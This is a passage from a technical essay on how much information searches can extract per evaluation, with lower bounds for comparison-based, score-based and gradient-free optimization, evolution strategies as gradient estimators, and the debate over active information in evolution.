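Felsenstein, an evolutionary biologist, and Tom English accept the mathematics of the later theorems. Their first objection, as The Panda's Thumb restates it, is that the set of "searches" includes processes that ignore fitness and others that prefer low fitness. Most of these processes are impossible when organisms reproduce and their genotypes affect how well they do so. Felsenstein and English showed in a simple model that the remaining processes find fitter genotypes much more effectively than random guessing, even on a very rough fitness landscape.

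Their second objection is that, physically, most things interact weakly with most other things. In Felsenstein's example, moving a pebble in a back yard bends a few blades of grass but doesn't rearrange the trees and fences. *Dembski's argument in Chicago* (The Panda's Thumb, 2014) applies this to genes. Those active in different tissues or at different times are much less likely to interact strongly, so a mutation in one usually leaves the effects of the others intact. This makes the fitness landscape far smoother than it would be if fitnesses were assigned at random.

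Ewert replied that this still relies on something beyond natural selection, such as laws or self-organization, to supply a useful landscape. That is true, but Felsenstein answers that the laws can simply be those of physics and the self-organization can simply be reproduction. This leaves open why the laws of physics are as they are. The theorems could help answer that question only if someone knew how likely different laws were, and not knowing this isn't evidence that a uniform distribution is correct.

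A reader of Dembski's post made the related objection that any deterministic natural process will have a great deal of active information if its outcome is called the target. Ewert replied that this chooses the target after the fact, whereas in a real search the target isn't known beforehand. The reply is fair, but it also counts against Ewert's own example, the evolution of birds, because people picked birds as the target only after evolution had produced them.

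These replies defeat the inference to a designer. They do not establish how smooth real landscapes are, or how quickly selection can climb them.

### Active information as bookkeeping

Dembski and Marks ask anyone who reports an evolutionary simulation to state how hard the problem is for blind search and how much active information the search contains. Whatever their motives, the request is sensible, because a program may succeed more because of its setup than its search method. *What Does the Study of Evolutionary Algorithms Contribute to the Design Debate?* describes the usual setup as a list of variables, a set of values for each, and a fitness for every combination. People make all these choices before the search begins.

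The information in an encoding is the easiest to measure. Suppose an engineer wants a pattern of 40 on-off cells and builds mirror symmetry into the encoding, so the program varies only 20 of them. If exactly one pattern works, the encoding supplies 20 bits, provided that pattern is symmetric; otherwise the program can never find it. Weaker knowledge provides less information. Dembski and Marks calculate that knowing the letter frequencies of English gives about 0.71 bits per character, which would come to about 20 of the weasel phrase's 133 bits if the phrase were typical English.

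We can measure the information a scoring function supplies in the same way. Suppose the weasel's scorer revealed only which of four seven-character blocks were completely correct, and the program locked those blocks. Over 1,000 tries, this would give the search an advantage of about 30 bits over 1,000 blind guesses. A scorer that marked each letter separately would give it an advantage of about 123 bits.

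Intermediate goals are another common form of help, but adding more of them does not always improve a search. Dembski and Marks tested this with a sequence of three phrases, using the letter frequencies of each phrase to guide the search for the next. The last phrase has 171 bits of endogenous information. Going through all three phrases supplied 29 bits of active information, but skipping the middle one supplied 50, because the difficulty of reaching the middle phrase outweighed what it contributed.

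The natural way to measure the information built into a neural network's architecture is by the chance that randomly chosen parameters perform the task. If that chance is one in 2³⁰ for one architecture and one in 2²⁰ for another, choosing the second gives the search 10 more bits before any training. We can use the same formula to count pretraining as built-in information.

Such accounts have two weaknesses. First, the share credited to each part of a setup can depend on the order in which one adds the parts. A score that rewards partial solutions may help a great deal with an encoding that keeps similar solutions close together, and hardly at all with one that scatters them. Second, the total depends on the baseline. Adding 27 useless symbols to the weasel's alphabet would raise the endogenous information by 28 bits, and a program that never used those symbols would be credited with 28 more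 bits of active information even though its search had not changed.

When two optimizers face the same problem with the same number of evaluations, the baseline p cancels, and their active information differs by log₂(q₁/q₂). Differences in their encodings, scorers or starting points still affect the result, so a comparison meant to rank the search methods has to use the same setup for both.

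## Count the bits each fitness evaluation can supply

When two searches share a setup, any difference in what they learn about the target must come from their evaluations, and the form of the feedback limits how much they can learn from each one. Most evolutionary algorithms use scores only to compare candidates, so each comparison gives them at most one bit. Teytaud and Gelly (2006), in *General lower bounds for evolutionary algorithms*, used this to derive a limit on how fast any comparison-based method can search.

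### The limit for comparisons

Suppose a score depends on d parameters, each between 0 and 1, and the best setting could be anywhere. For each parameter the search has to name an interval of length ε that contains the best value. Together these intervals form a box of volume ε^d. The proof counts the ways a search can end:

1. Each comparison has two outcomes (ignoring ties), so n comparisons have at most 2ⁿ sequences of outcomes.
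2. Once any random choices are settled, the sequence of outcomes fixes everything the search does, including the box it names at the end.
3. The search can therefore end with at most 2ⁿ different boxes, which cover a total volume of at most 2ⁿε^d. If the best setting is equally likely to be anywhere, this is also the highest possible chance of success.
4. To succeed with probability at least 1 − δ, the search needs

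n ≥ d log₂(1/ε) + log₂(1 − δ).

The first term is the number of bits needed to specify the box. The second term hardly matters, because allowing the search to fail half the time saves only one comparison.

The formula implies that each comparison at best multiplies the error by 2^(−1/d), where d is the number of parameters. This halves the error for one parameter but reduces it by only about 0.00007% for a million. Locating all million parameters to a precision of 0.01 takes at least 6.6 million comparisons.

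The argument assumes only that the function's best point could be anywhere, so the limit holds even for very easy functions. A search can reach the limit on some of them. For example, if the score is the sum of each parameter's distance from its best value, comparing the scores at the two ends of a parameter's interval shows which half contains that value. Teytaud and Gelly use a similar digit-by-digit search to argue that the bound is tight.

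### Bits per selection

An algorithm that produces a whole generation before selecting can make many comparisons at once. The most it can learn from a generation is the base-2 logarithm of the number of possible results. For 1,000 offspring:

| What the algorithm learns | Most bits per generation | Most bits per evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Which one is best | 10 | 0.01 |
| Which 10 are best | 78 | 0.08 |
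| Which 500 are best | 995 | 0.995 |
| The full ranking | 8,529 | 8.5 |

Keeping the best half of the offspring is close to optimal for selection, because the number of ways to choose a subset peaks there, but it still yields less than one bit per evaluation. Keeping only the single best offspring yields far fewer bits per evaluation, though it may still suit someone with many machines. A thousand parallel evaluations can cut the number of generations by a factor of about 10 compared with one comparison per generation, and a million can cut it by about 20.

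These counts assume that any subset of the offspring could be the best one, but on smooth functions most subsets can't be. If the score is the distance from a hidden point, some sphere around that point encloses the selected offspring and excludes the rest, and spheres can divide 1,000 points in only a limited number of ways. Teytaud and Fournier (2008), in *Lower bounds for evolution strategies using VC-dimension*, use this limit to reduce the maximum for a generation of λ offspring to V log₂ λ bits. V is the size of the largest set of points that the function's level sets can divide in every possible way, which is d + 1 for distance functions with d parameters. With 10 parameters, selecting 500 of 1,000 offspring yields at most 110 bits instead of 995. The reduction disappears when there are more parameters than offspring, as is usual for neural networks.

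A full ranking can carry more information than a selection. The hundredth candidate can land in any of 100 places among those already tried, so its rank can carry up to 6.6 bits. The limit per comparison still holds, because sorting the candidates takes many comparisons, but this matters little when evaluating a candidate takes far more resources than comparing two.

Teytaud and Gelly constructed a search over d parameters that scores the d + 1 corners of a simplex (a triangle, if there are two parameters) and uses their ranking to pick one of (d + 1)! equal pieces. With 10 parameters, 11 evaluations shrink the region by a factor of about 40 million, or 2.3 bits per evaluation. They designed the fitness function to suit the method, so the example proves only that such speeds are possible. For the more natural distance functions, Teytaud and Fournier found that ranking 2d offspring per generation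 can keep the number of generations from growing with d.

### Exact scores

A score with k possible values carries at most log₂ k bits. Droste and colleagues proved that if any member of a set S could be the unique best candidate, a search needs at least about log₂|S| / log₂ k evaluations. A pass-or-fail grade for a reinforcement learning episode carries at most one bit. A score stored as a 32-bit number carries at most 32 bits, so locating a million parameters to a precision of 0.01 takes at least about 208,000 evaluations. Noise in the scores raises that number.

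Whether a score comes near its capacity depends on how the function encodes the target. Suppose the target is a hidden string of n binary digits, and correct digits earn 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on according to position. Written in binary, the total shows which digits are right. One evaluation therefore reveals all n bits, and the search can try the correct string on its second evaluation.

At the other extreme, suppose a 20-digit string scores 1 if entirely correct and 0 otherwise. The formula gives a minimum of 19 evaluations, but even the best strategy needs about 524,000 on average. A wrong guess is nearly certain in advance, so a score of 0 carries almost no information. An intermediate case is a score that counts the correct digits before the first mistake. According to Doerr (2018), *Complexity Theory for Discrete Black-Box Optimization Heuristics*, finding an n-digit string then takes about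 n/2 evaluations if the search knows the order of the positions. Each score therefore supplies about two bits on average, although it has n + 1 possible values.

Exact scores also supply less information when their scale is arbitrary. Droste and colleagues return to the string with weights 1, 2, 4, 8, but pass its scores through an unknown increasing function. In the worst case, the search can then learn only the ranking of the candidates from their scores, and the number of evaluations rises from fewer than two to at least the order of n/log n. A method that uses only ranks behaves identically under every such rescaling. The chapter *Lower Bounds for Evolution Strategies* describes this kind of robustness as the benefit such methods get in return for using less information.

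### Why gradients escape the bound

Teytaud and Gelly exclude gradient descent because each derivative is a real number, and an exact real number can hold unlimited information. Computers store derivatives at finite precision, so the counting argument still applies to them, but the resulting bound is trivial. A gradient with a million 16-bit derivatives can hold 16 million bits, more than the 6.6 million the earlier example requires, so the minimum is one step. Backpropagation produces the whole gradient with about as much compute as three evaluations.

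A gradient can contain far less useful information than its size suggests, partly because many of the stored digits seem unnecessary. Kim (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Lower Bounds for Bit-Constrained Stochastic Optimization*, cites a 12-billion-parameter language model that NVIDIA pretrained on ten trillion tokens in a four-bit format, with results comparable to those of eight-bit training.

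Noise removes much more information. Kim studies a simple bowl-shaped function whose lowest point is hidden. The optimizer receives each gradient with random noise added and compressed to a limited number of bits. Suppose each derivative depends on a hidden plus or minus sign, and the noise is ten times as large as the effect of that sign. One derivative then carries at most about 0.007 bits about the sign, and a million of them carry at most 7,200 bits. That limit is still over 200 times the capacity of a 32-bit score, and noise would also reduce the information in the score.

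For this class of functions, Kim proves that the number of steps must be at least of the order of

(σ²d / gap) × max(1, d/B),

where σ² is the variance of the noise in each derivative and the gap is how far above the minimum the final score may be. Compressing the gradient to one bit per parameter need not change the order of this bound, but compressing it to a tenth of a bit per parameter multiplies it by ten. Kim makes no claim that the formula describes the training of language models, whose loss functions are far more complicated.

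The remaining problem is that the answers a search receives can be redundant. In *Tight Lower Bounds for Binary First-Order Oracles for Convex Optimization*, Basu, Kerger and Molinaro (2025) consider a search for any point of a convex region hidden inside a large box. After each miss, the search receives d numbers describing a flat boundary with the whole region on one side, which is similar to the information in a gradient. Specifying the location takes roughly d log(R/ρ) bits, where R is the size of the box and ρ the size of the region. In the worst case, the number of answers needed is at least on the same order. Each answer of d numbers therefore contributes only about one bit to the location, up to a constant factor.

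The search can't save effort by reading only a few of the numbers each time. Basu and colleagues prove that a search that requests them one by one needs at least on the order of d² log(R/ρ) of them. These are worst-case results, in which the answers are chosen to be as unhelpful as possible. But on Kim's bowl without noise, a single gradient gives the exact distance and direction to the lowest point. So the amount of useful information in a gradient depends on the class of problems, as it does for scores.

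### How close real algorithms come

The standard test problem for such limits is counting ones. The score is again the number of correct positions, now for a hidden string of n binary digits. If the hidden string is all ones, the score is the number of ones. There are n bits to learn, and each score carries at most log₂(n + 1) bits.

The simplest evolutionary algorithm for this problem is the (1+1) evolutionary algorithm, which has one parent and one offspring. It copies the current string, flips each digit with probability 1/n, and keeps the copy if it scores at least as well. When k digits are wrong, the chance of flipping one of them and nothing else is about k/(e n), where e ≈ 2.718. The wait for the next improvement is therefore about e n/k evaluations, and adding up the waits for all values of k gives roughly e n ln n evaluations.

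Hwang, Panholzer and colleagues (2014), in *Probabilistic analysis of the (1+1)-evolutionary algorithm*, proved a much more precise result. As *Towards a More Practice-Aware Runtime Analysis of Evolutionary Algorithms* (2018) gives it, the average is

e n ln n − 1.8925n + (e/2) ln n + 0.5978…

evaluations, apart from an error that vanishes as n grows. For 1,000 digits this comes to about 16,900, of which the last wrong digit alone accounts for about 2,700.

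The best strategies need far fewer evaluations. According to Doerr, the minimum lies between about n/log₂ n and 2n/log₂ n for large n. The upper figure comes from a line of work that Paul Erdős and Alfréd Rényi began in 1963 with puzzles about weighing coins. Their strategy is to score a batch of random strings and then work out the only hidden string consistent with all the scores. A random guess at 1,000 digits nearly always scores between 450 and 550, so its score carries about 6 bits instead of the maximum of 10.

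| Method, for 1,000 digits | Evaluations | Bits gained per evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| (1+1) evolutionary algorithm | about 16,900 | 0.06 |
| Flip one random digit, keep if no worse | about 6,800 | 0.15 |
| Flip each digit once, in order | at most 1,001 | about 1 |
| Best strategy using exact scores | roughly 100 to 200 | 5 to 10 |

The evolutionary algorithm's use of comparisons explains only part of this gap. Any method limited to comparing pairs needs at least about n comparisons, but *Ranking-Based Black-Box Complexity* (2011) shows that a method using full rankings can finish in on the order of n/log n evaluations. Limited memory isn't the main cause either. *OneMax in Black-Box Models with Several Restrictions* (2015) proves that a search that remembers one string and sees only rankings can still finish in on the order of n evaluations.

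Most of the loss comes from how the algorithm produces candidates. Any method that makes each new string by mutating a single parent, and treats all positions and both digits alike, needs at least the order of n log n evaluations, even with exact scores. Doerr points out that this holds even if the algorithm has already identified the answer, because blind mutation still takes that many evaluations to produce it. *Ranking-Based Black-Box Complexity* also shows that combining two earlier strings is enough to reduce the number of evaluations to the order of n. A ceiling on bits per evaluation therefore limits how fast an algorithm can be, but it is a poor predictor of the algorithm's actual speed.

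### The bit-equivalent of reward

Bits are easy to count when the target is a string, but most searches aim at a high score that many candidates could reach. Zhu and Van Roy (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, propose a conversion from performance to information, which they call the bit-equivalent. For an expected reward ρ, it is

B(ρ) = min I(θ; A), over all ways of choosing A with expected reward at least ρ,

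where θ stands for the unknown facts about the environment, A is the chosen action, and I is mutual information, the amount that one variable reveals about the other. (Strictly, the minimum is an infimum.) B(ρ) is the least an agent must know to do that well.

Suppose a prize worth 1 is equally likely to be in any of eight boxes. A blind choice earns 1/8 on average, so that reward has a bit-equivalent of zero. Winning every time requires 3 bits of information about the prize's location. Winning half the time requires only about 0.6 bits, so most of the 3 bits go into raising the success rate from 50% to 100%.

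The measure excludes facts that don't help with the choice. If there are two options and their rewards are exact real numbers, trying one can reveal unlimited information about its reward, but choosing between them never requires more than one bit.

Zhu and Van Roy use the measure to ask whether an agent can keep improving by learning more. If there are infinitely many options with unrelated rewards, the average bit-equivalent of what an agent earns over T rounds is at most log₂ T. After a million rounds this limit is about 20 bits, the same as the outcome bits from keeping the best of a million random draws. In their contrasting example, the agent sets an endless row of switches, each of which adds a hidden amount to the reward when it is on. The amounts average −1, with a standard deviation of 1. An agent that gradually considers more switches can raise its average bit-equivalent in proportion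 to T, because what it learns about one switch remains useful when it sets the others.

In this example, each unit of expected reward requires at least 2 nats, or about 2.9 bits, so an expected reward of 100 requires at least 289 bits. The agent can get this information only from its feedback, so the ceilings above set a minimum number of evaluations. A search that learns only which of two settings is better needs at least 289 comparisons, and one that receives 32-bit scores needs at least 10 evaluations.

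Applying the same conversion to a trained network would require a probability distribution over the tasks it might have faced, and the result would depend on that distribution. So far Zhu and Van Roy have defined the measure only for bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among fixed options and its choices don't change the environment.

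## How evolution strategies estimate a gradient

A method that uses only scores can estimate a gradient by combining the scores of many candidates close to the current one. Salimans and colleagues did this with an evolution strategy (ES) on Atari games. ES estimates the gradient of the score averaged over nearby candidates. This gradient can differ from the one that backpropagation computes.

### The estimator

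Let w be the list of d parameters and f(w) its score. ES draws a list u of d independent random numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, then scores the candidate w + σu. The smoothed objective is the average score of such candidates:

J(w) = E[f(w + σu)].

To differentiate it, write the average as an integral over all candidates z, each weighted by how likely the program is to draw it:

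J(w) = ∫ f(z) p(z) dz, with p(z) proportional to exp(−|z − w|² / 2σ²).

Moving w changes no candidate's score. It changes only the chance of drawing each candidate, so we differentiate p and never f. The derivative of p(z) with respect to w is p(z)(z − w)/σ². Since z − w = σu, this gives

∇J(w) = E[f(w + σu) u] / σ.

The program approximates the expectation using N perturbations. It multiplies each perturbation by its score, averages the results and divides by σ.

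The score can therefore have jumps. Suppose the score is 1 when a single parameter is positive and 0 otherwise. Its derivative is zero wherever it exists, so gradient descent would not move the parameter. Here J is the chance of drawing a positive candidate, which rises smoothly with the parameter and has a slope of about 0.4/σ at the jump.

Gradient-based reinforcement learning often has the same difficulty, and it usually smooths the problem by randomizing the program's actions instead of its parameters. Salimans and colleagues point out that the noise in the resulting gradient estimate grows almost in proportion to the number of actions in an episode. ES perturbs the parameters only once per episode, so its noise doesn't grow with the number of actions. This favors ES when episodes are long and actions have lasting effects.

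### Four perturbations by hand

Suppose the score for two parameters, x and y, is 10 − (x − 3)² − (y − 1)². At the point (1, 2), the score is 5 and the true gradient is (4, −2). In this example, σ is 0.1, and the perturbations are whole numbers to keep the arithmetic short.

| Perturbation | Candidate | Score | Score minus mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (1.1, 2.1) | 5.18 | 0.155 |
| (1, −1) | (1.1, 1.9) | 5.58 | 0.555 |
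| (−1, 2) | (0.9, 2.2) | 4.15 | −0.875 |
| (0, −1) | (1.0, 1.9) | 5.19 | 0.165 |

Weighting each perturbation by its raw score gives an estimate of (16.5, 6.8), which has the wrong sign for y. The four perturbations add up to (1, 1) instead of zero, so the baseline score of about 5 shared by all the candidates pushes the estimate toward (1, 1). Subtracting the mean score first gives (4.0, −5.8). Both signs are right, but the y component is still far off because four perturbations are a small sample.

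Subtracting a baseline from the scores doesn't bias the gradient estimate if the baseline is independent of the perturbation, because the perturbations average to zero. The mean score isn't independent, since it includes each candidate's own score, so using it as the baseline multiplies the estimate by (N − 1)/N on average. Sun, Schaul and colleagues (2012) derived optimal baselines in *Efficient Natural Evolution Strategies*.

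Salimans and colleagues also used mirrored pairs, scoring both w + σu and w − σu. Subtracting one score from the other cancels whatever they share, including the effect of curvature. In the example, (1, 1) and its mirror image score 5.18 and 4.78, while (1, −1) and its mirror image score 5.58 and 4.38. Dividing each difference by 2σ gives slopes of 2 and 6 along the two directions. The average of 2 × (1, 1) and 6 × (1, −1) is (4, −2), which is exactly the gradient. The slopes are exact for any quadratic score, but the average is exact only because these two directions are perpendicular and of the right length, which random directions rarely are.

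Mirroring uses two evaluations per direction. Kaya and Hashemi (2026), in *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, replaced the mirror image with a baseline, the mean score of all the other candidates, and used the saved evaluations to try new directions. With the same number of evaluations, this roughly halved the mean squared error in two blocks of a language model, but it seldom changed final performance. The clear gains came from halving the evaluations per step and fitting more steps into the same time.

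### Normalizing scores and sharing seeds

Most versions also rescale the scores. Salimans and colleagues replaced them with ranks so that one extreme candidate could not dominate a step. They found that this made ES less likely to settle in a local optimum early in training.

Recent work on language models often uses z-scores instead, which subtract the mean and divide by the standard deviation. This discards the size of the differences, which can be harmful when there are few candidates. With two mirrored pairs, the z-scores of their two differences are always +1 and −1, however large or small the gap between them. Even if both directions improve the score, the step goes backward along the weaker one.

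*Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Cho and Han, 2026) tested this on three language models and two tasks, with answers marked only right or wrong. With two pairs per step and z-scores, accuracy collapsed in all six combinations. With raw differences, it improved in five and held steady in the sixth, the smallest model on math problems. Ties were not the main cause of the collapse. In one typical setup, 19% of pairs tied, so both pairs tied in only about 4% of steps.

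Parallel ES workers need to exchange only their scores because they share random seeds, the numbers a computer starts from when generating random draws, and can use them to regenerate each other's perturbations. At 32 bits per number, a score takes 4 bytes, while a perturbation of a billion parameters takes 4 gigabytes.

Generating and moving all those random numbers still takes time. EGGROLL, introduced in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, builds the perturbation of each weight matrix from a few columns and rows, often one of each. In that case, a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix needs 8,192 random numbers instead of 16.8 million. Kaya and Hashemi calculated that this shortcut adds only 0.098% to the variance of the estimate when the score is locally linear. They also constructed a score with a maximum that the method moves away from, so the shortcut can fail on some functions.

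### The parent method

This form of ES is a simplified version of natural evolution strategies, a general framework presented in *Natural Evolution Strategies* (Wierstra, Schaul and colleagues, 2011). Older evolution strategies, from the 1960s and 1970s, kept the best candidates and mutated them. Natural evolution strategies instead maintain a probability distribution over candidates and move it toward higher expected score. They can adjust the distribution's spread as well as its center, which lets them search widely at first and then narrow the search.

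Following the plain gradient fails when the search also adjusts the spread, σ. The search must shrink σ to locate a peak precisely, but the typical update grows as 1/σ, so it overshoots as it closes in. Wierstra and colleagues solve this with the natural gradient, which measures a step by how much it changes the distribution. For example, moving the center by 1 hardly changes a distribution with a spread of 100 but completely changes one with a spread of 0.01. The program computes the natural gradient by multiplying the plain gradient by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix, which describes how sensitive the distribution is to each of its parameters.

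If σ is fixed and equal in all directions, that matrix only multiplies the gradient of the center by σ². The direction stays the same, so a learning rate can provide the same scaling. Salimans and colleagues saw no benefit from adapting σ and kept it fixed. Learning the spread of every parameter and all their correlations is impractical for large networks, because a million parameters would require about 500 billion numbers.

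### Large perturbations favor broad peaks

With a small σ, J is nearly the same as f, but a larger σ can change which solution is best. Suppose f depends on one parameter and has two widely separated bell-shaped peaks, one with height 10 and standard deviation 0.1, the other with height 6 and standard deviation 1. Smoothing with σ = 0.1 lowers them to about 7.1 and 6.0, so the narrow peak is still higher. With σ = 0.2 they fall to about 4.5 and 5.9, and the broad peak is higher.

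For smooth scores in general,

J(w) ≈ f(w) + (σ²/2) × (sum of the second derivatives of f).

That sum is negative at a peak, and more negative at a sharper peak. *Zeroth-Order Optimization Finds Flat Minima* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses this relation to prove that a method based on mirrored pairs approaches the flattest minimum of a sufficiently smooth convex loss. *Agentic ESOpt* (2026) starts with a large σ to encourage exploration and flatter solutions, then shrinks it during training to follow the original score more closely.

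Lehman, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator*, compared ES with finite differences, which estimate a gradient from tiny changes to each parameter. On a ring-shaped landscape, ES with a large σ settled in the hole, where the score is lowest, because most candidates around that point landed on the high ring. On a ridge that narrowed toward the top, a large σ kept ES from climbing as far as finite differences did. But ES could cross a flat gap that stopped finite differences, and it stayed put when the slope ended in a cliff with nothing on the far side. Finite differences with momentum also crossed the gap, but they ran off the cliff.

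They then trained networks of about 167,000 weights to make a simulated humanoid walk, using ES, a genetic algorithm and TRPO, a gradient-based reinforcement learning method. All the networks scored about 6,000. When the researchers added random noise to the weights, the ES networks kept significantly more of their performance than the others. This supports the claim that ES favors robust solutions, although TRPO differs from ES in other ways besides the size of its perturbations.

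### When the estimate matches the true gradient

In *Evolution Strategies Converges to Finite Differences*, Raisbeck, Allen and colleagues (2019) objected that the distinction fades in high dimensions. A random perturbation has a length close to σ√d, with a spread of only about 0.7σ, so nearly all candidates lie in a thin shell around w. ES then gives almost the same estimate as finite differences taken along random directions at that distance. The disagreement is partly over the meaning of finite differences, since Lehman and colleagues assume tiny steps while Raisbeck and colleagues allow steps as long as those of ES. Both groups agree that ES follows the true gradient only if the perturbations are small enough.

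*Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* proves that, as d grows, the gradient of J converges to the gradient of f if σ shrinks faster than 1/√d. The distance σ√d then goes to zero, so almost all the candidates land where the score is nearly linear. The theorem requires f to have a well-behaved gradient within some fixed distance of w, but allows jumps farther away. It also assumes that f grows no faster than a polynomial, and that the lengths of w and of the gradient at w stay bounded as d grows.

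A cubic function shows how smoothing can distort the gradient. Smoothing w³ gives w³ + 3σ²w, whose slope at zero is 3σ² instead of the true slope of zero. Across d parameters, such errors can add up to the order of σ²d. The total error need not vanish if σ shrinks exactly as fast as 1/√d, and it can grow without limit if σ shrinks more slowly.

The theorem describes the average over infinitely many perturbations and doesn't specify how many are enough for a network of a given size. In one direct check, Kaya and Hashemi perturbed blocks of 256 weights in a language model. The average over 8,192 mirrored pairs had a cosine similarity of about 0.98 with the gradient from backpropagation (1 means the same direction). That is 32 pairs per weight, far more than is feasible for a whole model.

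ES can also make progress when σ is so large that every candidate scores worse than the parent. Salimans and colleagues had thought it crucial that some candidates score better. In the two-parameter example, raising σ to 5 gives the four mirrored candidates scores of −15, −35, −55 and −75, all below the parent's 5. The differences between these scores still give the exact gradient, (4, −2), because curvature lowers all four by the same 50 points.

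Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, observed this in language models. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on small Sudoku puzzles, with 30 candidates per step and σ = 0.001. Partway through training, the share of candidates that beat the parent fell to about zero, yet the parent kept improving. Smaller perturbations produced some better candidates but slower progress, because tiny irregularities in the score drowned out the differences between directions. Moving toward only the best of the 30 also worked, though less well than averaging them all. Dailey and colleagues derive a best size for the perturbations in a quadratic model,

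σ = (2s² / tr(Q²))^(1/4),

where s is the size of the irregularities and tr(Q²) is the sum of the squared curvatures. Rougher scores call for larger perturbations, and stronger curvature calls for smaller ones.

### Mutate and accept

Many evolutionary methods mutate a candidate, compare its score with the original's and keep one of the two, without averaging anything. Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020) proved in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* that the simplest such method also follows the gradient on average when mutations are small.

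Their procedure adds normal random noise of size σ to every parameter of a single network and accepts any mutation that doesn't raise the loss. Whether a small mutation raises the loss depends only on its component along the gradient, so the procedure rejects the half of mutations that point uphill. Averaged over all mutations, with rejected ones counted as no movement, the step is σ/√(2π), or about 0.4σ, straight downhill. Its length doesn't depend on how steep the slope is.

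If the procedure accepts a worse network with probability e^(−βΔ), where Δ is the increase in the loss, the average step is instead an ordinary gradient descent step with a learning rate of βσ²/2. In both cases, random noise is added to the average step.

Whitelam and colleagues checked the result on networks trained to reproduce a sine wave. For a network with eight hidden layers and 7,489 parameters, they averaged the parameters over 100 separate runs and got nearly the same network as gradient descent. The match disappeared when they made the mutations a thousand times larger.

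This equivalence doesn't extend to the amount of computation required. In the 7,489-parameter network, the average downhill movement per mutation is 0.4σ, but the typical total movement is about 61σ, nearly all of it sideways. Averaging many runs removes the sideways movement, but each run needs its own evaluations.

The correspondence also covers only one network changing in small steps. Whitelam and colleagues exclude populations that exchange information and mutations that alter a network's structure. Recombination can join useful changes from two parents, which mutate-and-accept cannot do because it has only one parent. A diverse population can occupy several distant peaks at once, whereas an average of networks from different peaks may land in the valley between them. A large mutation can cross such a valley in one step, even though the local gradient gives no information about the other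 side.

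## How the cost of gradient-free search grows with the number of parameters

With d parameters, each evaluation near the current parameters measures the slope in only one of d directions. A search that uses only scores may therefore need about d times as many evaluations as a method that receives the whole gradient. Theorems confirm this factor for the hardest functions. Fine-tuning a large language model takes far fewer evaluations than this factor implies, apparently because changing its parameters in most directions has little effect on the score.

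### The factor of d

Methods that use only scores are decades old, but they had almost no guarantees on running time before Nesterov (2011) showed, in *Random gradient-free minimization of convex functions*, how that time depends on the number of parameters. *How to Look Inside the Black Box* describes this dependence as central.

Nesterov's method picks a random direction u, scores two points and estimates the gradient of a function f, which it is trying to minimize, as

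ĝ = ((f(w + σu) − f(w)) / σ) u.

For small σ, the average of ĝ is the true gradient g. But the average of its squared length can be as much as d + 4 times |g|², because most of each random direction points sideways. Long, erratic estimates require short steps. If L is the largest curvature of f, a step of size h lowers f on average by at least

h|g|² − ½Lh²(d + 4)|g|².

The best step size is h = 1/(L(d + 4)), which guarantees a decrease of |g|²/(2L(d + 4)). Gradient descent guarantees a decrease of |g|²/(2L), so the random method needs d + 4 times as many steps. Each step of the random method takes two function evaluations, while a gradient descent step using backpropagation takes about as much compute as three. For a million parameters, the random method needs roughly 670,000 times as much compute.

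Nesterov proved that a gradient-free method needs at most about d times as many steps as gradient descent on smooth convex functions, where d is the number of parameters. (A convex function is bowl-shaped, with no separate local minima.) The same bound holds when accelerated versions of the two methods are compared.

### Noisy scores

Training usually scores a network on a random sample of data, so the scores are noisy. Duchi, Jordan and colleagues (2014) studied this case in *Optimal rates for zero-order convex optimization*. With noisy gradients, the error after k steps shrinks in proportion to 1/√k. With two scores per step instead of a gradient, it shrinks in proportion to √(d/k), where d is the number of parameters, so the search needs d times as many steps to reach the same error.

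The table gives the order of magnitude for 1,000 parameters and a target error of 0.1, leaving out constants.

| Feedback at each step | Steps to reach error ε | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy gradient | 1/ε² | 100 |
| Slopes in m directions, same sample | (1 + d/m)/ε² | 10,100 for m = 10 |
| Two scores, same sample | d/ε² | 100,000 |
| One score per sample | at least d²/ε² | 100 million |

Measuring more directions per step reduces the number of steps but hardly changes the total number of evaluations until the number of directions approaches the number of parameters. Duchi and colleagues also proved that no method using such evaluations can do better by more than a constant factor, or in some cases a logarithmic one.

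The gap between one score and two is large because two candidates scored on the same sample share much of its noise, and subtracting one score from the other cancels the shared part. ES gets this benefit if it tests all its candidates on the same data. Organisms that live in different places or years are closer to the last row.

Jamieson, Nowak and Recht (2012) showed in *Query Complexity of Derivative-Free Optimization* that when every score contains fresh noise, the error after T evaluations is at least of the order of √(dσ²/T), even on strongly convex functions, which curve upward in every direction. Here d is the number of parameters and σ² is the variance of the noise. With noisy gradients, the error on such functions falls as 1/T. Reducing the error tenfold therefore takes about 100 times as many scores but only 10 times as many gradients, so the disadvantage of using scores grows with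 the precision required.

Jamieson and colleagues also studied searches that learn only which of two candidates is better. If each answer is right with some fixed probability above one half, however close the candidates are, the error can fall exponentially with T. With ordinary Gaussian noise, comparisons between nearly equal candidates are right only about half the time, and the lower bound on the error becomes √(d/T), the same as for noisy scores. Jamieson and colleagues found a comparison-based method that matches this dependence on T, so using only the order of the scores need not make the error fall more slowly with T, although the method's error is larger by a factor of about d.

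### Exact scores

Two recent papers show that, for broad classes of convex functions, the factor of d remains even when scores are free of noise. This needed proof because an exact score can in principle hold unlimited information, which a clever search might be able to use. *Near-Optimal Lower Bounds for Randomized Algorithms in Exact Value Zeroth-Order Convex Optimization* (Zhang, 2026) proves that the factor is unavoidable, up to logarithmic factors, when the function has a bounded slope but may have kinks.

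For smooth functions, Dorn, Dvinskikh and colleagues (2026), in *Lower Bounds For Gradient-Free Convex Optimization And Convex-Concave Saddle-Point Problems*, prove that the number of evaluations must be at least

(d / 4096) × min(d, √(LR²/ε)),

where R bounds the distance to the minimum. The bound holds even if the search may score any point to unlimited precision and compute for free between evaluations. Accelerated gradient descent needs on the order of √(LR²/ε) steps, so the factor is again d until the required precision is very high.

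The cap at d² comes from quadratic functions. A quadratic in d parameters has (d + 1)(d + 2)/2 coefficients. The search can determine them from the same number of exact evaluations and then calculate the minimum. For 1,000 parameters, this takes 501,501 evaluations.

### Signal and noise in one step

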